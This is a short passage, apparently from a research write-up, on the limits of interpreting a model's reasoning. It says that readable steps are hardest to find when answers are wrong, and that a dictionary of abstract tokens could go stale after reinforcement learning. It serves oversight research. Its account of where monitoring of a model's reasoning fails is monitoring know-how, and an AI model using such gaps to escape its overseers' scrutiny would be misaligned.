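In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results, failures to find readable steps are more common when the model's answer is wrong. Such a failure can therefore be a useful warning, but the method works worst on the cases an overseer most needs to understand. A dictionary of abstract tokens could have the same weakness if researchers built it mainly from problems that the model solves in the expected way.

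Such a dictionary could also go out of date. Use of token F grew considerably during reinforcement learning, and the token's meaning, if it had one, may also have changed. Developers would have to repeat the swap tests after each round of training, including on problems where the model gives a wrong or unexpected answer.
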